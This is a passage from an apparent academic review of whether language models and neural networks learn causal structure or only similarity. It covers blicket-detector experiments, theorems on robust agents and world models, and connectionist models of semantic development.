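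The same three tasks gave less consistent results for OpenAI's GPT-3. Its feature lists and its choices between words agreed at 72%, the same level as the two least similar human estimates. But its ratings of pairs accounted for less than half of the variation in either. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the model may lack the stable core of knowledge that people draw on in every task. It could also have had such a core but used the seven-point rating scale poorly. Xu and colleagues' results don't show which explanation is right, because their study examined a newer model's activations within a single task, not its answers across tasks.

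Neither study provides much evidence about whether networks learn causes. The distance from genes to stripes is the same as the distance from stripes to genes, so a table of distances can't show which produces the other. The people whose judgements Llama matched have causal beliefs, so a network with causal beliefs could match them too. Inconsistency between tasks isn't evidence that a network has only similarities either, because a fixed set of similarities should produce consistent answers.

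### Repeating causal statements

Anyone who thinks that language models hold only similarities has to explain why they often answer causal questions correctly. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the models repeat causal statements from their training text. For example, a scientist could establish that air gets colder with altitude by measuring temperatures at many heights and analysing the data under suitable assumptions, but a language model can get the same conclusion from Wikipedia.

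Zečević and colleagues define a meta structural causal model, whose variables are themselves causal facts about some other system. For example, countries where people eat more chocolate also have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79, presumably because wealth increases both. A learner can't work out from these figures alone what would happen if a government made everyone eat more chocolate. A learner who has read that wealth explains both can answer that the number of laureates would not change, despite having only observed text. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. On this view, a model will repeat false causal claims just as readily, which would explain why its answers are unreliable.

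A proof would have to trace the facts to their source in the training data and show that repeating them minimises error. Zečević and colleagues consider this infeasible or extremely difficult, so they tested only how well models answer causal questions. In one test, they told models that A causes B, B causes C and so on, then asked whether an earlier item causes a later one. GPT-3 got 45% of twenty such questions right, and GPT-4 got all of them right. The researchers suspect that GPT-4's training data included the questions, because an earlier version of their paper was already online.

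They do not raise this suspicion about another test, which uses causal chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right and GPT-4 got all six. Nobody had written down what a Quab causes, so GPT-4 must have combined the statements in the question. This contradicts the conjecture as they state it. The result is still consistent with a weaker version, in which the model has learned a verbal pattern for joining sentences that contain "causes" but has learned nothing about what an intervention would do.

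Zečević and colleagues also suggest that a learner can gain understanding from measurements but not from reading an article. Rehder's students are a counterexample, because they judged unfamiliar shrimp after only reading about them. Whether a learner can apply a causal belief to something new seems to matter more than where the belief came from.

### Imitation and discovery

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has long argued that children build causal theories and revise them through experiment. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue that language models are instead cultural technologies, efficient at imitating people and passing on what people already know. To find out how far imitation goes, they compared models with children at designing new tools and discovering new causal structures. They concluded that machines may need more than large-scale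 language and image data to do what a child can do.

Much of Gopnik's research on causal discovery uses a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. Any one blicket is enough under a disjunctive rule, while a conjunctive rule requires all of them. A learner has to work out which objects are blickets and which rule applies, and general knowledge is little help because the objects' powers are arbitrary. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022), children exploring such a machine took about twelve actions on average under either rule.

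Early language models did badly at causal reasoning. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), researchers told the models how a striped machine and a dotted machine had behaved, described a few trials with a checkerboard one, and asked which of the other two it resembled. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and reports that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM could not infer causal structure from observations alone. It also describes the results of *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which models reliably found disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones, a bias similar to that of adults.

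Later models do much better. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik, renamed the blickets "nexioms" so that neither people nor models could rely on what they knew about the original task. Each learner could test any combination of four objects as often as they liked. The table gives the share of trials in which learners identified both the rule and the exact set of nexioms.

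| | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 outscored the adults under both rules. When it solved a conjunctive puzzle, it used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for the adults who solved one. Samiei and colleagues point out that the best human explorers averaged only 8.5, but these were six people selected for their high performance.

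Alderete and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard blicket puzzle, so they made the task harder. After the model had set off the detector a few times, the rule changed without warning, and nothing in the instructions suggested that it could. In 81 of 110 attempts, the model kept testing long enough to see evidence of the change, and in 79 of those it found the new rule. Twelve of its fourteen failures came from answering just before any such evidence appeared. When the new rule required three objects together, its success rate after seeing evidence fell to about 80%. Alderete and colleagues say that current agents cannot revise their hypotheses in this way, but their results suggest that the model usually could, and that its main weakness was stopping too soon.

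With four objects and two rules, these puzzles have only 32 hypotheses, which a model can check against its results one by one. Scientists often have to decide what to measure, and the evidence can mislead them. High altitude once seemed to protect people from cholera, but people lower down were catching it from contaminated water. *CausalGame*, a set of games from 2026, recreates this difficulty by having a model design drones and run its own experiments. All 29 leading models and agents tested consistently failed to find the causal relationships they needed to win. Gopnik's contrast between imitation and discovery therefore no longer holds for simple causal puzzles, though it may still hold for research with misleading evidence.

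### Experiments described in text

The results on nexioms are surprising if training on text teaches a model only which things occur together. The main reply to the argument from training, which would explain these results, is that text records more than passive observations. People also write about what happened when they changed something, as in repair manuals, recipes and reports of clinical trials, and they explain why it happened.

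A drug can seem to help because doctors prescribe it mostly to patients who are resistant to the disease. Hospital records might show 74% survival with the drug and 32% without it, while a report of a randomised trial shows 25% with it and 40% without. To predict both documents well, a model has to distinguish patients whose doctors chose the drug from patients who received it by lot. So where writers distinguish seeing from doing, the training objective rewards a model for making the same distinction. Zečević and colleagues accept that this is a "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem, since the training data can contain the causal assumptions that a learner needs according to the theorem. They think that models gain only stored answers this way.

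Andrew Lampinen and colleagues argued in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) that a model can also learn how to experiment. They trained agents only to imitate an expert that first intervened to find out which variables affected which, then used the results. When the agents could act for themselves, they experimented in the same way and used causal links that had never appeared in their training. Language models could also apply such strategies to new cases when given a few worked examples with explanations. If this argument is right, GPT-5's success with nexioms is to be expected.

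Learning from other people's experiments may still be less effective than choosing one's own. Samiei and colleagues had some adults watch a replay of another participant's tests and their outcomes. Under the conjunctive rule, 45% of the watchers identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the people who had chosen the tests, although both groups saw the same evidence. A language model that learns from existing text also relies on tests it did not choose, though whatever hindered the watchers may not affect it.

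The reply refutes the claim that training on text could never produce causal structure, but it does not establish that training does produce it. Lampinen's agents succeeded because they could intervene in the new situation, whereas a model that answers a single question about a painted raccoon has to rely on what it learned in training. What it learned will also be uneven, because people write a great deal about interventions on drugs and engines but very little about interventions on most features of most kinds of thing. Where they have written nothing, the causal hierarchy theorem applies again, unless the model can carry over assumptions from cases that people have described.

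Even where text describes interventions, a model could learn two separate sets of associations, one for passages about prescriptions and one for passages about randomised trials. It would then answer correctly about any drug that both kinds of passage cover. But given hospital records for a new drug and an account of how doctors chose whom to treat, it would have no trial results to repeat, whereas a model with causal structure could use the account to work out whether the drug helps.

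## The case that capable networks must learn causal structure

A different argument starts from what a capable network can do, regardless of what its training rewards. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent (any system that chooses actions to achieve something) that keeps making good decisions however its surroundings change. They prove that an observer who knew all of these decisions could use them to work out the causal graph of the agent's surroundings. They conclude that such an agent must have learned a causal model, whatever its design.

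### Regret and changes to the environment

In the simplest version, the agent makes a single decision. It may observe some variables first, and a utility function then scores the decision according to the state of the world. A policy is a rule for choosing a decision from the observations, and an agent's regret is how far its policy falls short of the best one:

regret = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy

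In the forest of skunks and raccoons, suppose someone sells 70-cent tickets that pay a dollar if a striped animal is a skunk. Naturally striped animals are skunks 90% of the time, so a ticket on one earns 20 cents on average, and an agent that always buys has no regret. If kind causes stripes, only half of the painted animals are skunks, so a ticket on one of those loses 20 cents on average and the best policy is not to buy. An agent that treats natural and painted stripes alike will keep buying, with a regret of 20 cents for each ticket on a painted animal.

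Richens and Everitt describe such changes as local interventions. A local intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f depends on no other variable. It can set the variable to a fixed value (as do(X = x) does), move an object two metres to the left, or turn every yes into a no. A rule such as "paint only the skunks" is not local, because it makes an animal's stripes depend on its kind. If stripes caused kind, the rule would create a loop, so an experimenter could use it only after ruling out that possibility.

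A mixture of interventions picks one of several local interventions at random, with fixed probabilities. For example, someone might roll a die for each animal, paint the animal if the die lands on six, and otherwise leave it alone.

### Three theorems

The first theorem concerns agents with no regret. For almost all decision tasks, the best policies under every mixture of local interventions determine the causal graph of all the variables that affect utility, along with their probabilities. The exceptions have zero probability, as in the causal hierarchy theorem. For example, if a variable changes how widely the payoff varies but not its average, the best decision never depends on that variable, so we can't learn about it from the agent's choices.

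The second theorem allows some regret, in which case the observer recovers an approximate causal model. When the regret is small, the error in the model's probabilities grows linearly with it. The observer may miss weak causal links. The third theorem is the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can work out a policy with low regret under these interventions. Together, the theorems imply that an approximate causal model is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of robustness.

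Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To judge these patients' risks without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge to do equally well.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, by which observations alone almost never determine the effects of interventions. Together, the two results give sceptics a further argument, because they imply that no training method can make a network robust to every local intervention if the network's training data and built-in assumptions do not determine the causal graph. Richens and Everitt accept this and leave open whether current training methods are enough, since their theorems describe only what a network must have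 learned if it is robust.

### Recovering a graph from bets

The proof relies on finding the point at which an agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets on whether a variable Y will be 0 or 1, and wins a dollar if it is right. An experimenter holds another variable, X, at 0. With chance r she also forces Y to 1, and otherwise she leaves Y alone. The agent knows r but has to bet before it learns what happened. If p is the chance that Y is 1 when she leaves it alone, the overall chance that Y is 1 is

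r + (1 − r) × p

When r is 0, the agent bets on 0, so p must be below 0.5. The experimenter then raises r and finds that the bet flips at r = 0.2. An agent without regret flips exactly when the two outcomes are equally likely, so 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.5, which gives p = 0.375.

Next she sets X to 1. The agent now bets on 1 from the start, so she forces Y to 0 instead and finds the point where the bet flips. Finally, she repeats this without setting X.

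| What she does to X | Value she forces on Y | Bet flips at | Implied chance that Y = 1 when left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to 0 | 1 | r = 0.2 | 0.375 |
| Sets it to 1 | 0 | r = 0.375 | 0.8 |
| Leaves it alone | 0 | r = 0.3 | 0.714 |

Setting X changes the chance that Y is 1, so X causes Y. The chance of 0.714 must be a weighted average of 0.375 and 0.8, so X is 1 about 80% of the time. This last step depends on the proof's assumption that the list of variables includes every common cause. The experimenter has learned about X without observing either variable, even though the agent bet only on Y.

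With more variables, she works backwards from the payoff. To find the direct causes of Y, she changes one variable at a time and holds the others fixed. Once she knows how X affects Y, she can use bets on Y to find out what affects X, and so on up the graph.

Regret makes the estimate of p less precise. If the agent's regret could be as high as 2.5 cents a bet, the first flip might come anywhere between r = 0.18 and r = 0.22, and she could conclude only that p lies between about 0.36 and 0.39. She would then miss a cause that changed p by 0.01.

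### What the proof assumes

The agent's bets reveal only what matters to its payoff. If Y caused X instead, setting X would never change a bet on Y, so the experimenter could not tell X from an unrelated variable unless the payoff also depended on X or the agent saw X before betting. A network could therefore be perfectly robust at one task and have learned nothing about the causes of anything else.

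Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision does not change the variables that the payoff depends on. This is true of predicting and classifying but not of driving a car. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version of the result without this assumption and applied it to several agents acting together. In a shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, they work through a case in which the decision affects X and the payoff depends on Y. They infer from the agent's choices that Y is 0 with probability 0.7 when X is 0 and 0.1 when X is 1, so X must affect Y. This method requires an agent with no regret and does not recover how the decision affects X.

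Another assumption is that the agent knows which intervention has taken place. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, an online commentary, objects that real agents have to find this out through their senses. One of the paper's authors replied that adapting without this information is strictly harder, so it requires at least the same knowledge. The reply is correct, but it does not show that any agent could manage the harder task. The agent in the betting example observes nothing before it bets, so it cannot know when to switch unless someone tells it r.

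The most demanding assumption is the range of interventions. Mixtures of local interventions can produce any probability distribution over the variables, including combinations that never occur in practice. Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to fewer changes to have part of the causal model, but they do not prove this.

### Agents that can reach many goals

An agent that does well under every intervention has, almost by definition, some way of working out what interventions do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) accept in *General agents contain world models* that assuming such performance is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model". Their theorem instead assumes that the agent can reach many goals in an environment that stays the same.

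In this setting, an action in one state leads to each possible next state with some fixed probability. These probabilities make up the world model that an observer tries to recover. Suppose a robot will press a sticky button 50 times and has to choose between two goals, having the button work at most k times or having it work more than k times. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely. If its choice switches when k is around 30, the button must work about 60% of the time.

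The accuracy of this method depends on how long a sequence of steps the agent can handle, n, and on its failure rate, δ. A failure rate of δ means that the agent reaches each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. For a transition with true probability P, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and goals of 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent and at most 0.14 for one that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent. So even an unreliable agent must have learned a lot if it can pursue long goals. But if an agent can reach only goals that take a single step, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

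Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered models still had low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This matters because real systems also tend to be good at many things and very bad at a few.

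However, this theorem establishes less causal knowledge than the one about interventions. The agent must learn the effects of its own actions, but when two features of the environment change together, it need not learn which causes the other. Adapting to a changed environment therefore requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

Several papers from 2026 weaken the assumptions further. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of their environment. An agent that chooses partly at random must still learn about its environment, but the model recovered from it is less accurate.

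*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average, not on every goal. It also shows that when an agent sees only part of its environment, even-money bets may reveal only whether it should think each outcome more or less likely than not, so two environments with different probabilities can call for exactly the same bets. Offering the agent a choice between a bet on the outcome and a lottery with known odds solves this problem. With ten lotteries at evenly spaced odds and an agent without regret, the typical error in the estimated probability is at most 0.05. The chance r in the betting example serves the same purpose as the lottery's odds.

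Nayebi's result is also limited, because even an agent that knows exactly what each action leads to may be unable to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent makes a distinction that none of its tasks require.

### From behaviour to readable concepts

All of these methods recover a model from an agent's choices. *An Illustrated Summary* argues that the phrase "world model" is therefore misleading, because it suggests a part of the agent that represents the world and that the agent consults when deciding. The recovered graph also depends on the observer's choice of variables. Questioning a language model about salt intake and blood pressure could produce one graph, and questioning it about dietary habits and life expectancy could produce another. It would be odd to conclude that the model contains a separate graph for every list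 of variables.

To make the objection clearer, suppose an agent is only a long list that gives the best bet for each intervention at finely spaced values of r. The experimenter could recover the causal graph almost exactly from the agent's bets. Yet no entry in the list represents the fact that X causes Y, and changing one entry changes only one bet. A real network with many variables has too little room for such a list, so it probably uses something more compact. The theorems do not determine what that is or whether a probe could find it.

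Richens and Everitt avoid the stronger claim in their formal result, which describes the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. Richens and colleagues likewise say their theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan. Their method has a practical advantage over probes because it works without access to a network's activations.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with an agent's internals. In its setting, nobody tells the agent which version of the environment it is in. Yamin, Deka and colleagues prove that if two versions require different actions in the same situation, a sufficiently good agent's memory must differ between them. To guarantee that one can also read from the memory what each action would do, they must also assume that the memory contains enough information to predict how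 well the agent could do on a set of test goals.

They tested both ideas in a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork. In some episodes the up and down controls are reversed, and nothing in the corridor reveals this. An agent without memory reached the correct end 19% of the time, worse than guessing, because it often dithered at the fork. Three kinds of agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. When an agent first arrived at the fork, a probe on its internal state could not detect whether the controls were reversed. After the agent had tried one arm and come back, the probe was right at least 97% of the time for agents with memory, but still 50% of the time for the agent without.

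The researchers then trained a second small network to predict the agent's next position from its memory and chosen action. The table shows how often the prediction at the fork was wrong for the agents with memory.

| Agent's memory | Agent's success | Errors using the memory | Errors ignoring the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last few positions and actions | 88% | 33% | 47% |
| A running summary of positions | 75% | 17% | 46% |
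| A running summary of positions and actions | 78% | 28% | 48% |

Memory helped with prediction in every case. But even in a world with only two versions and one fork, the most successful agent had the memory that was hardest to decode, although its lead in success rate was within the variation between training runs.

### How close real models come

No test can show that a model has low regret under every mixture of interventions, and good performance in familiar conditions is not enough to infer it. A network can predict planetary orbits accurately without having learned the force that produces them. Current language models clearly meet this premise in part. The best can work out hidden and changing rules in blicket puzzles, but they failed at *CausalGame*, where the evidence was misleading and causal knowledge would have helped most.

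Models that learn from raw sensor data must also discover which variables there are before they can learn how these affect one another. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) found that interventions helped models generalise to larger groups of agents, but this result excluded models that relied on laser-based distance sensors. The paper calls learning robust causal representations from such data with few interventions "practically intractable". Language models avoid some of this difficulty because they learn from text in which people have already divided the world into drugs, diseases and symptoms.

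Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) proved in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that an agent able to carry out a limited set of intentions, such as picking up any uncovered block, must have a predictive model of the situations those intentions involve. It does not need a model of anything else. They then used a language model to predict the results of a simulated robot's actions on a tabletop. The robot earned higher rewards when it consulted the language model only about actions likely to succeed than when it consulted the model about every possible action.

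This makes it more useful to ask where a network has causal structure than whether it has any. If a model makes good decisions under many different interventions on a set of variables, its behaviour contains causal knowledge about them, even if nobody can find it in the activations. But good decisions about drugs and diseases would not show that the model has causal knowledge about skunks and their stripes.

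## The case that learned covariation produces theory-like concepts

Learning which properties go together may be enough to give a network theory-like concepts, even without data from interventions. Many connectionists hold this view. They model the mind as a network of simple units, and explain learning as gradual change in the strength of the connections between units. In their 2004 book *Semantic Cognition*, the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland argued that a network trained only to predict the properties of things shows many of the effects that other psychologists had attributed to theories. *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2007) summarises the simulations behind this claim.

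### A network that predicts properties

Their network, based on a design by David Rumelhart, answers questions such as what a canary can do. It has one input unit for each of eight plants and animals and one for each of four relations ("is a", "is", "can" and "has"). To ask the question, the researchers switch on the units for "canary" and "can". Activity passes through two internal layers to the output units, where "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing" should come on. After each answer, the training procedure measures the errors and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce them.

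Since each thing has its own input unit, nothing in the input makes a canary more like a robin than like a rose. Each thing produces a pattern of activity in the first internal layer, and training shapes these patterns. The patterns serve as the network's concepts because the network makes similar predictions about things with similar patterns.

Murphy and Medin had objected that similarity can't explain why some features matter more than others. To test whether a network could find the important features without help, Rogers and McClelland invented sixteen items with six properties each. Every property belonged to exactly four items, so all the properties were equally common. But half the properties occurred together in groups, so that items 1 to 4, for example, all had properties A, B and C. The other half were scattered, so items that shared one of them usually shared little else.

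Before training, the connections are small and random, and all sixteen patterns are nearly the same. When the network trains on thing 1, the errors for A, B and C push its pattern in the same direction. Things 2, 3 and 4 produce the same three errors, so their patterns move the same way. A scattered property d also pushes things 3, 6, 10 and 13 together, but their other properties pull them apart, which cancels most of the effect. Once things 1 to 4 have similar patterns, learning that thing 1 has A also improves the predictions for the other three. Errors also change the patterns more when they pass back through connections that already make useful predictions, so the early advantage of A, B and C over scattered properties grows.

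The network learned to group the sixteen items by their bundles of properties. It learned the bundled properties quickly and the scattered ones much later. Rogers and McClelland call this sensitivity to coherent covariation: properties count for more when they vary together with many others. Nobody specified how much each property should count or gave the network a reason why the bundles exist.

### Effects that psychologists had credited to theories

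Children treat different features as important for different kinds of thing. In an experiment by Jason Macario, children extended a new fact about an unfamiliar object to others of the same colour if they thought it was food, but to others of the same shape if they thought it was a toy. Rogers and McClelland trained their network on a world where trees are big and flowers small, birds are bright and fish dull, and size and brightness are otherwise unrelated to kind. They gave it four new objects that differed in size and brightness. When the objects had roots, the network grouped them by size, and when they had skin, it grouped them by brightness. Size varies with many other properties among plants in this world, but with none among animals.

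People also hold beliefs that contradict what they see. Some children shown a photograph of an echidna with no visible feet said it could move "because it has feet", which could be a sign of a theory about movement. The network did something similar with pines. Most plants in its training data had leaves, but the pine did not. After 150 corrections on this point, the network still predicted that the pine had leaves, because the pine shared so many other properties with other plants. It got the answer right later in training.

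The psychologist Susan Carey argued that children between four and ten reorganise their concepts as they acquire a theory of biology, and come to see plants and animals as the same kind of thing, living things. To model this, Rogers and McClelland trained the network to predict a thing's visible qualities on every question, but its parts and behaviour only when the question was about them. At first the network grouped the red rose, robin and salmon together, and the yellow sunfish, daisy and canary together. Later it regrouped them into plants and animals, although the training had not changed. The visible qualities came up more often in training, but the parts and behaviours were more strongly correlated with one another.

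Snedeker (2008), in *Reading Semantic Cognition as a theory of concepts*, noted that this changes the network's concepts only if those concepts are its internal patterns. If they are its input and output units, the network learns new facts about a fixed set of concepts. The internal patterns seem the better choice, since they determine which things the network treats alike.

These simulations show that covariation can produce the effects, but not that it does so in children. Rogers and McClelland chose the training data to make the mechanism visible, and they acknowledge that real birds are not all bright. Marcus and Keil (2008), in *Concepts, correlations, and some challenges for connectionist cognition*, called the models "seriously underconstrained" and "importantly incomplete". Still, because covariation can produce these effects in a network, it is no longer good evidence of a causal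 theory if a language model has coherent categories or weighs properties differently depending on the subject.

### The mathematics of learning broad distinctions first

The network with eight plants and animals learned to separate plants from animals before it separated birds from fish, much as infants do. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explained this order with a simpler network whose learning they could solve exactly. It has one internal layer and is linear, which means that each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. One of their examples has four items and seven features:

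| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits such a table into separate patterns, each linking some items to some features. Each pattern has a strength, its singular value s, which in this table can be found by counting shared features. The canary has three features and shares two of them with the salmon and one with each plant. For the pattern common to all four items, these counts add up to 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, and s is the square root, about 2.65. For the contrast between animals and plants, subtracting the plant counts leaves 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, so s is about 1.73. For canary against salmon, 3 − 2 = 1, so s is 1, as it is for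 oak against rose.

Saxe and colleagues proved that a network that starts with very small connections learns each pattern along its own curve:

a(t) = s × e^(2st/τ) ÷ (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a(t) is how strongly the network expresses the pattern at time t, a₀ is its small starting value, and τ sets the pace of learning. The curve is almost flat at first, then climbs steeply and levels off at s. It climbs sooner for stronger patterns. With a₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1, the network has half learned the common pattern at time 1.5, the contrast between animals and plants at 2.2, and the contrasts within each group at 3.5.

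Adding up the patterns gives the network's prediction for any item and feature, where 1 means yes and 0 means no:

| Time | Canary grows | Canary moves | Oak moves | Canary flies | Salmon flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

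At time 3, the network can tell animals from plants but partly predicts that salmon can fly, although no salmon in its training data flew. It has learned that some animals fly before it has learned which ones. It makes the same kind of error when it predicts that the pine has leaves. A network without an internal layer never makes this error, because it learns all the patterns at the same rate, so their contributions to the prediction that salmon fly always cancel.

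The mathematics also covers what happens when the network learns a new property of a familiar item. Suppose someone teaches it that canaries have a certain enzyme, changing only the connections to the new output unit. The network then extends the property to another item in proportion to how well the two internal patterns match:

prediction for the other item = (canary's pattern · other item's pattern) ÷ (canary's pattern · canary's pattern)

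The dot means multiplying the patterns unit by unit and adding the results. At time 2, the network predicts the enzyme at 0.94 for the salmon and 0.57 for the oak. After full training, the predictions fall to 0.37 and 0.14. Children's generalisations also tend to become narrower with age.

This formula is a similarity rule. The network extends a property to things with similar patterns, as an exemplar theorist would expect, but it has learned the space in which it measures similarity. The result supplies the feature weights that similarity accounts lacked, so it improves on those accounts more than it competes with them.

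It also removes an apparent circle. To know which features matter for a category, a learner seems to need its members, and to pick out the members it seems to need the features. Saxe and colleagues show that the network finds both at once if the category is coherent enough. They consider a category of K items that tend to share L features, hidden among N items and M features:

coherence = (p − q)² ÷ (q(1 − q)) × K × L ÷ √(N × M)

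A member has each of the category's features with probability p, and features occur elsewhere with probability q. If the coherence is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category. When p = 1 and q = 0.5, the first factor in the coherence is 1. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items and 40 features then has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. With only 30 items, the coherence falls to 0.95, and the network can't distinguish the category from noise.

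*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends this explanation to language models, although they are nonlinear and don't receive tables of features.

### Context, relations and the choice of features

A single learned space is still too rigid to match people's similarity judgments. When asked whether Paris, Berlin or York is most similar to London, most people choose York, the only English city of the three. When the choices are Paris, Liverpool and York, most choose Paris, the only capital. A fixed set of distances can't produce both choices, because York would have to be both closer to London than Paris is and further away.

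Giallanza, Rogers and Cohen, in *An Integrated Model of Semantics and Control, Part 2*, built a network that learns during training which items tend to occur together. Given a few items, it averages their internal patterns, infers the context from the average, and gives more weight to the dimensions that matter in that context. A raven is normally more similar to a robin than to a skunk, but for someone planning the colours of a painting, the raven and the skunk belong together. Giallanza and colleagues report that, of the models they compared, only theirs performed like people on all the classic tasks. People compare the same colours differently for hair and for clouds, which has been used to argue that they must rely on theories. The model weakens that argument because its contexts come from covariation too.

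Another development concerns the format of concepts. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, argue that lists of numbers can represent relations, definitions and theories as well as similarities. Simply adding the vectors for "lightning", "fire" and "cause" would not record which event caused which. But a network can first bind each event to a role, for instance by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and then add the results:

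(cause × lightning) + (effect × fire)

Swapping the two events gives a different vector, so this one has a direction. Piantadosi and colleagues compare a vector's meaning to that of a fraction stored in a computer as two whole numbers, (a, b). In that pair, a is the numerator only because the rules for adding and multiplying pairs treat it as arithmetic treats numerators. Similarly, a vector's meaning depends on what the rest of the network does with it, and closeness to other vectors is only part of that.

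This is a good reply to the argument that a language model can represent only similarities because it uses vectors. It shows that vectors can encode causal direction, but not that training on covariation leads a network to form vectors that do.

Some philosophers conclude that psychologists were wrong to separate similarity from causal knowledge. *Bridging the Gap between Similarity and Causality* (Bloch-Mullins, 2018) argues that each depends on the other. Plums and lawnmowers have endless properties in common, such as weighing less than 10,000 kilograms, so a learner needs something besides similarity, such as causal knowledge, to pick out the relevant ones. The learner also needs similarity to decide how far a theory applies. Someone who believes that wings make birds fly still has to judge whether a bat's wings are enough like a bird's for the same explanation to hold.

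Bloch-Mullins's argument about selection also applies to the choice of properties, which the connectionist simulations take as given. She describes biologists who tried to classify organisms without theory, by giving every feature equal weight, and found endless ways to divide an organism into features. Rogers and McClelland's network learns how much each property matters, but the researchers wrote the list of properties. A language model gets much of its list from human vocabulary, which people shaped partly by their causal beliefs. Some of the knowledge that networks seem to learn from covariation may therefore be knowledge that people had already put into words.

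### Changes imposed from outside

The chief objection is that covariation does not distinguish cause from effect. In Saxe and colleagues' equations, what the network learns depends only on its starting point and the table of correlations. The forest of skunks and raccoons would therefore produce the same network whether kind caused stripes or stripes caused kind, and nothing in its training would lead that network to treat painted stripes differently from natural ones. Saxe and colleagues themselves include working out causal structure among the abilities beyond their linear model.

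Rogers and McClelland reply that experience also contains sequences of events. In other versions of Keil's story, the raccoon wore a skunk costume, or received an injection when young and grew up looking and smelling like a skunk. The youngest children tended to call it a skunk in either case, while older children mostly did so only when the change seemed biological, as with the injection. Rogers and McClelland suggest that children learn the difference partly from dressing up. A friend disguised as Dracula keeps many of his usual properties and looks like himself again when the costume comes off, so a child will predict events better by keeping track of who is wearing it. The injection may remind children of caterpillars and tadpoles, which look different as adults.

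Rogers and McClelland sketched a network that could learn in this way but did not build it. As support, they cited a 1997 simulation by Yuko Munakata and colleagues. Its network received sequences in which objects disappeared behind a screen and reappeared when the screen moved away. The network learned to keep a representation of the hidden object, which it needed to predict the reappearance. This is the right sort of memory for seeing through a disguise, though the hidden-object task is much simpler.

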